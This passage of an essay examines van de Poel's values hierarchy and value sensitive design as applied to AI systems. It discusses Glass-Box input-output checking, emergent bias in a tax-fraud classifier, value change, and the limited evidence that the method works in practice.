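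In 2012, Alan Borning, a co-author of the primary statement of value sensitive design, and Michael Muller made a seemingly opposite complaint, that the approach too readily assumes universal values. They wanted people using it to treat lists of values more cautiously and to make the voices of both participants and researchers clearer. Friedman, Hendry and colleagues (2020), in *The future of value sensitive design*, report that the field has adopted many of these proposals. For example, it is now good practice to include a section where researchers disclose their background and relevant personal values. The Groningen study supports the worry about lists, since clarity did not fit into a list from the literature.

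Van de Poel thinks the two criticisms may reflect the same situation. Designers have to work amid disagreement about values and uncertainty about morality, so tying the approach to one moral theory would be undesirable. He hopes that deliberation can produce what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on design requirements while disagreeing, to some extent, about the values behind them. For example, a farmer and a campaigner might both accept nests, the farmer because they keep eggs clean and the campaigner because hens want them.

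This is a good reason not to rely on a single theory, but it does not tell a designer what to do when the theories recommend different designs. The two criticisms are also compatible, because someone can assume that a value is universal without having an argument for it. As Dignum's team describes the shale gas debate, the two sides agreed on the values but disagreed about the requirements, which is the reverse of an overlapping consensus. The parties in such a debate need an overlapping consensus, but calling it the goal does not help them reach it.

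Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may satisfy the most powerful stakeholders and still be morally unacceptable, because it neglects marginalised people or future generations. Deliberation has the same weakness if these people are absent, as future generations always are. Mouter and colleagues expect policymakers to have little interest in value sensitive design where one party dominates and does not need the others' consent, although these are the cases where weaker stakeholders need it most.

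Designers may lack power too. In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues (2021) quote Friedman and Hendry's admission that how best to account for power "remains an open question", and give the example of a change that Apple made to the iPhone in 2017. Some apps had been using the hardware addresses of nearby devices connected to the phone to work out users' locations without permission. Apple blocked all apps from accessing these addresses, and some legitimate network tools stopped working. The tools' developers might have preferred to specify privacy in a way that kept them usable, for instance by asking each user for consent, but Apple had already made that choice.

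## Machine learning systems and the problem of checking the result

A values hierarchy for an AI system can look much like one for a henhouse. For example, Aizenberg and van den Hoven's privacy hierarchy has an opt-in and homomorphic encryption as design requirements, and a tester can check both. Its third norm, a right to erasure, is harder to check if the system learns from its data, because deleting someone's record from a database does not remove whatever a model has already learned from it.

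Ilse Verdiesen's 2017 hierarchy for autonomous weapons has accountability at the top, with transparent decision-making and insight into the algorithm beneath it. The requirements include showing the weapon's sensor images and letting an independent body, such as a war tribunal, download the changes the algorithm has made through learning.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

Outsiders cannot always inspect an algorithm in this way, because it may be too complex to explain or its owner may keep it secret. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes using van de Poel's hierarchy with every requirement at the bottom limited to the system's inputs or outputs. Together these requirements form a transparent "box" around the system. Monitoring, simulation or formal verification then shows whether the system stays inside it.

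Their example is a system that decides on mortgages. Under privacy, they suggest the norm that customers should reveal only what they already tell the tax agency. The matching requirement is that no other data enters the system, which is easy to check. Fairness is more complicated, because it could mean at least three things:

- Fairness between bank and customer might require the bank to grant any mortgage whose monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income.
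- Fairness between customers might require the same decision for people in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, who ask for loans within $5,000 of each other.
- Fairness over time might require the bank not to change its policy drastically without warning.

Somebody has to decide which customers count as similar, and Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that this decision can introduce bias. If the bank compares customers by expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs, even though a monitor could enforce either definition perfectly.

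The box can also be too tight or too loose. Suppose a rule caps a bank's mortgage rate at one and a half times the central bank's rate. If the central bank's rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, but if it is zero, the bank would have to lend for free. Setting the mortgage rate two percentage points above the central bank's avoids this problem, but may not guarantee much fairness. Comparing each decision with every earlier one would be stricter, but very inefficient.

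Aler Tubella and colleagues left building an actual Glass-Box to later work. Staying inside the box guarantees only that the system meets the requirements, although they write that it can guarantee adherence to a value. People can still dispute whether those requirements amount to fairness.

### Bias that nobody put in

*Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) uses the example of an imaginary tax department that wants a neural network to select tax returns for extra scrutiny. The network takes in facts such as the amount owed, the exemptions claimed and any earlier suspicion of fraud, and outputs a yes or no. It can learn to imitate experienced civil servants, or learn from data on which selected returns turned out to be fraudulent.

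The example resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Slingerland, Ongena and van Steenbergen (2024) recount in *Developing Public Values Based AI Systems Using Value Sensitive Design* that the illegitimate use of personal information led algorithms to wrongly classify parents as fraudsters.

One of the values at stake is freedom from bias. A designer following the hierarchy might start by requiring that the network not use ethnicity. But a postal code can stand in for ethnicity, so the designer must also exclude such proxies. The training data may still be unrepresentative, or may contain the prejudices of the civil servants whose decisions the network imitates. Even if the designer deals with these problems, the network may behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote.

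Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent because it is an unintended and unforeseen result of how the network learned, and opaque because a person inspecting the network may not be able to see it. A feedback loop could produce it, for example. The department discovers fraud only in the returns it examines, so if the network selects mostly returns from one group, most of the fraud the department finds will be in that group, and the network will learn to select even more of that group's returns.

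The network can therefore meet every requirement about its inputs and still be biased. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training it to be fair as well as to find fraud, which would make bias much less likely. But someone must then express fairness as a number. To compare how the network treats different ethnic groups, the department might also have to collect the information it had excluded from the inputs.

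### Three changes to the method

Umbrello and van de Poel respond by adapting value sensitive design in three ways. One is to use seven principles for "AI for social good", which Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and colleagues had already drawn up, as the norms in the middle level of the hierarchy. The values above them are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which come from the European Union's expert group on AI.

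For the tax department, the principle of "situational fairness" means removing irrelevant variables and their proxies from the data, but the example has already shown that this is not enough. The principle of "falsifiability and incremental deployment" addresses emergent bias by requiring the department to test the system in small steps before using it widely. Other principles address opacity by requiring explanations suited to the people who receive them. Umbrello and van de Poel note that the principles sometimes imply that designers should avoid certain machine learning techniques.

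A ready-made list makes a team less likely to forget a typical problem with AI. However, norms in van de Poel's hierarchy are supposed to specify what a value means in a particular context, and a general list cannot do that. "Situational fairness" is barely more specific than "fairness", so the team still has to do most of the translation. Umbrello and van de Poel partly acknowledge this by adding values from stakeholders and from analysis of the context.

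"Mapping Value Sensitive Design onto AI for Social Good Principles" separates values that a design should promote from values that it should respect. Promoted values, such as good health, come from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and lead to criteria that the design should meet as far as possible. Respected values, such as autonomy and fairness, lead to constraints that any acceptable design must satisfy. A health app that violates users' autonomy is therefore unacceptable, however much it improves their health. The distinction is meant to stop companies from using a worthy goal to excuse an unethical product, although somebody must still decide how strict each constraint should be.

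Designers may find constraints easier to think of than criteria. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 designers to choose a value and design an AI product around it in 20 minutes. The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing what fulfilling the value would look like. The exercise was short and did not follow a formal value sensitive design process, so it is only weak evidence about how a full project would go.

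The last change is to continue the process for the system's whole life. A team analyses the context, identifies values, formulates requirements and tests a prototype, then keeps monitoring the system after release. If the system develops a bias or has another unexpected effect, the team redesigns it and repeats the steps. This is the most important change for the tax department, because a check at launch cannot detect a bias that the network learns later.

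Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their method with Corona Datenspende, an app that Germany's disease control agency, the Robert Koch Institute, announced in April 2020. Users donated data such as their heart rate, sleep and postal code, which the institute used to map possible infections. Umbrello and van de Poel reconstructed the design after the fact, so the case does not show that their method improved an app. They also call it a contact-tracing app, although the one they describe maps symptoms. Several of their concerns come from the wider debate about tracing, such as the worry that employers might make an app compulsory or that users might feel safe and stop keeping their distance.

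The case still shows why requirements are not enough. The institute replaced users' names with pseudonyms, but someone might still be able to identify them. Inspecting the software could not show whether an app would make people careless. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend trials of increasing size, much as in drug testing. The institute, facing an emergency, had released the app without such trials.

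### Meeting a requirement and realising a value

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether the product achieves its purpose. A values hierarchy helps with verification because it ends in testable requirements. Validation checks whether a system that passes those tests protects privacy or treats people fairly. According to *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025), tests of AI systems use predefined scenarios and measures, while real-world validation may take several years.

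The tests may not measure the right thing. Kroes and van de Poel compared measuring a value with measuring a physical quantity such as temperature. An ordinary mercury thermometer placed in a single drop of water shows the temperature of the surroundings, not of the drop. Physicists can recognise this mistake because they have well-tested theories of heat, but nobody has comparable theories of fairness, so choosing a measure for it requires a further value judgement. Kroes and van de Poel concluded that values cannot be measured objectively, but that the choice of measure need not be arbitrary, because technical codes and standards can help to establish a reasonable consensus.

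People may also respond to a feature in a way that defeats its purpose. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, found a significant gap between the values that designers intend and those that systems realise. One of its examples is explainability, which may give users an unjustified belief that a system is trustworthy. Van de Poel points out that energy efficiency can have a similar problem. An efficient product is cheaper to run, so people may use it more and cancel out the saving, which economists call the rebound effect. The product would then still meet its requirement for energy per use, but do nothing for sustainability.

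A component can also work well even when the system as a whole fails. *Digital ethics by design* (Sattlegger, Alleblas and van de Poel, 2025) reports an example from a Dutch government IT professional who had worked on an app telling citizens which benefits they could claim. The team considered privacy, transparency and fairness in the algorithm. It also assumed that people failed to claim benefits because they did not know about them, but some may have distrusted the government, and a fair algorithm would not help them.

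Aizenberg and van den Hoven give an example of the same problem at a university. An algorithm might recommend courses that suit a student's grades and specialisation, which is the obvious purpose of academic advice. But meeting a human adviser can also help students discover new interests and support them when they are anxious. If designers specify only the quality of the recommendations, they could meet every requirement and still make the university worse.

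### When values change

Even a system that realises its intended values may not remain acceptable. Van de Poel distinguishes five kinds of change:

- A new value may emerge or become more prominent, as sustainability did in the second half of the twentieth century.
- An existing value may become relevant to a technology, often because the technology has unexpected effects.
- The relative importance of values may change.
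- People may come to understand a value differently. Google Glass, for instance, felt intrusive even when it was not recording, so its designers had to think about privacy of space as well as of information.
- The specification of a value may change. Safety requirements for a ship made of plastics and composites are quite different from those for a steel one.

A team can add a new value to its hierarchy or replace an old requirement, as European legislators did when they increased the space for each hen. The diagram is less useful for the other changes, because it does not show how important each value is and has no separate level for conceptions.

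*Understanding value change* (van de Poel, 2022) includes one proposal to treat value changes as changes in what people are justified in believing to be valuable. Experience with a technology can provide new moral knowledge, so a device that reflects the best current understanding may later turn out to be unacceptable. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of the internet, whose design allows information to be stored forever although many people would now rather be forgotten.

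Van de Poel therefore recommends flexible designs and faster learning. This seems sensible, but a flexible design that lets an owner strengthen a system's privacy protections also lets the owner weaken them just as easily.

### No clean starting point

The values hierarchy assumes that designers can begin with values. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, object that many technologies have no clear beginning. They discuss machine learning systems that score patients' risk of misusing opioids, based partly on details such as a criminal record or a history of sexual assault. These systems developed out of simpler record-keeping systems, so no team ever had the chance to build the right values in from scratch.

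A high score can also lead a doctor to dismiss what a patient says, even when her actual drug use is not high. An earlier proposal, which van de Poel co-authored, would add a step called reflexivity, in which a platform's provider regularly asks whether the platform still serves the right values. Pozzi and Tacq reply that this step helps little if the provider skips it. They want methods that patients and activists can use too. Their model is Turkopticon, a tool that let workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, share reviews to help them decide which tasks to accept.

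The objection is strong against a process that runs only from values down to requirements, but weaker against the hierarchy itself, because a team can also start with an existing system and ask what purpose each feature serves. For example, somebody could ask what purpose is served by including a patient's history of sexual assault in the risk score. But patients who ask this may not know which data the system uses, and even a good answer does not give them the power to change the system.

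### What van de Poel says is missing

In his 2024 text, van de Poel named three challenges for Design for Values as a whole. There seemed to be few good examples of teams applying it to several values throughout a project, with a systematic evaluation. Researchers had focused on early phases, such as finding and specifying values, and had paid less attention to making technical choices and realising values in use. Finally, there were "no good methods for validating whether a design indeed embeds the intended values".

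Research from 2025 and 2026 has done little to change this. *Designing Value-Sensitive AI* (2026), from the German research institute CAIS, summarises a systematic review by Christina Cociancig and Hendrik Heuer. They found that many AI studies cite value sensitive design without carrying out its conceptual, empirical and technical investigations together. In *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (March 2026), Stiehle, Funke and colleagues wrote that getting from abstract values to concrete requirements "remains challenging". They cited a 2025 review of ethical values in software that had found only two studies that considered this step.

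Stiehle and colleagues apply a method comparable to van de Poel's to digital platforms in general. They derive eight design strategies from the Digital Markets Act, a European law that regulates very large platforms. They then take 15 tactics, which are more concrete, from about 650 pages of compliance reports by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking and Meta. For example, as in a values hierarchy, the value of fair practice leads to the strategy of equal access, and one tactic for this is to let users install apps from other stores. The reports describe what the companies say they have built, and Stiehle and colleagues leave it to future research to test whether the tactics make platforms fairer.

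*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, February 2026) proposes another comparable method, which automates part of the checking. It expresses values as "normative goals", and software translates these into rules about what the system must do when a certain event occurs. Another program then searches for rules that conflict.

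One trial of this approach used a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The program found a conflict between two rules. When a patient reduced her consent while the system was tracking her outdoors, one rule required the tracking to stop and the other required it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer met to resolve the conflict. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would defeat the system's main purpose, so they agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the rule against outdoor tracking.

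The conflict had disappeared, but the system would now keep tracking a patient who had withdrawn her consent. In van de Poel's terms, the three had respecified privacy as anonymity, and no patient was there to say whether that was adequate. The program can usefully show that a set of rules is consistent, but consistent rules may still fail to respect privacy.

The most direct evidence about van de Poel's method comes from Sattlegger and colleagues. They taught Design for Values to 12 professionals at a Dutch government IT organisation, in two courses of six four-hour sessions between 2022 and 2024. Participants worked on two hypothetical AI systems, and one session covered building a values hierarchy. Months later, they remembered that session as one of the most helpful. But of the nine who responded to a series of statements, only two fully agreed that the course had given them practical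 tools for their daily tasks. Four disagreed, and three both agreed and disagreed.

Participants said they used the approach to reflect on values and conflicts early in a project, for instance when first talking to a client. They said they did not use it to translate values into technical requirements, which is the hierarchy's purpose. This fits van de Poel's worry that later phases are neglected. The sample was small and mostly self-selected, and the researchers had designed and taught the course. If anything, these conditions should favour the method, which makes the lack of technical use more informative.

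Slingerland and colleagues have planned a more direct test. They want to build a toolbox based on Umbrello and van de Poel's process, including an instrument that measures how far an AI system embodies public values. One group would develop a system with the toolbox and a control group would develop one without it. Experts in ethics and AI would then examine both systems for the intended values. In 2024, the researchers were still developing the protocol for the experiments.
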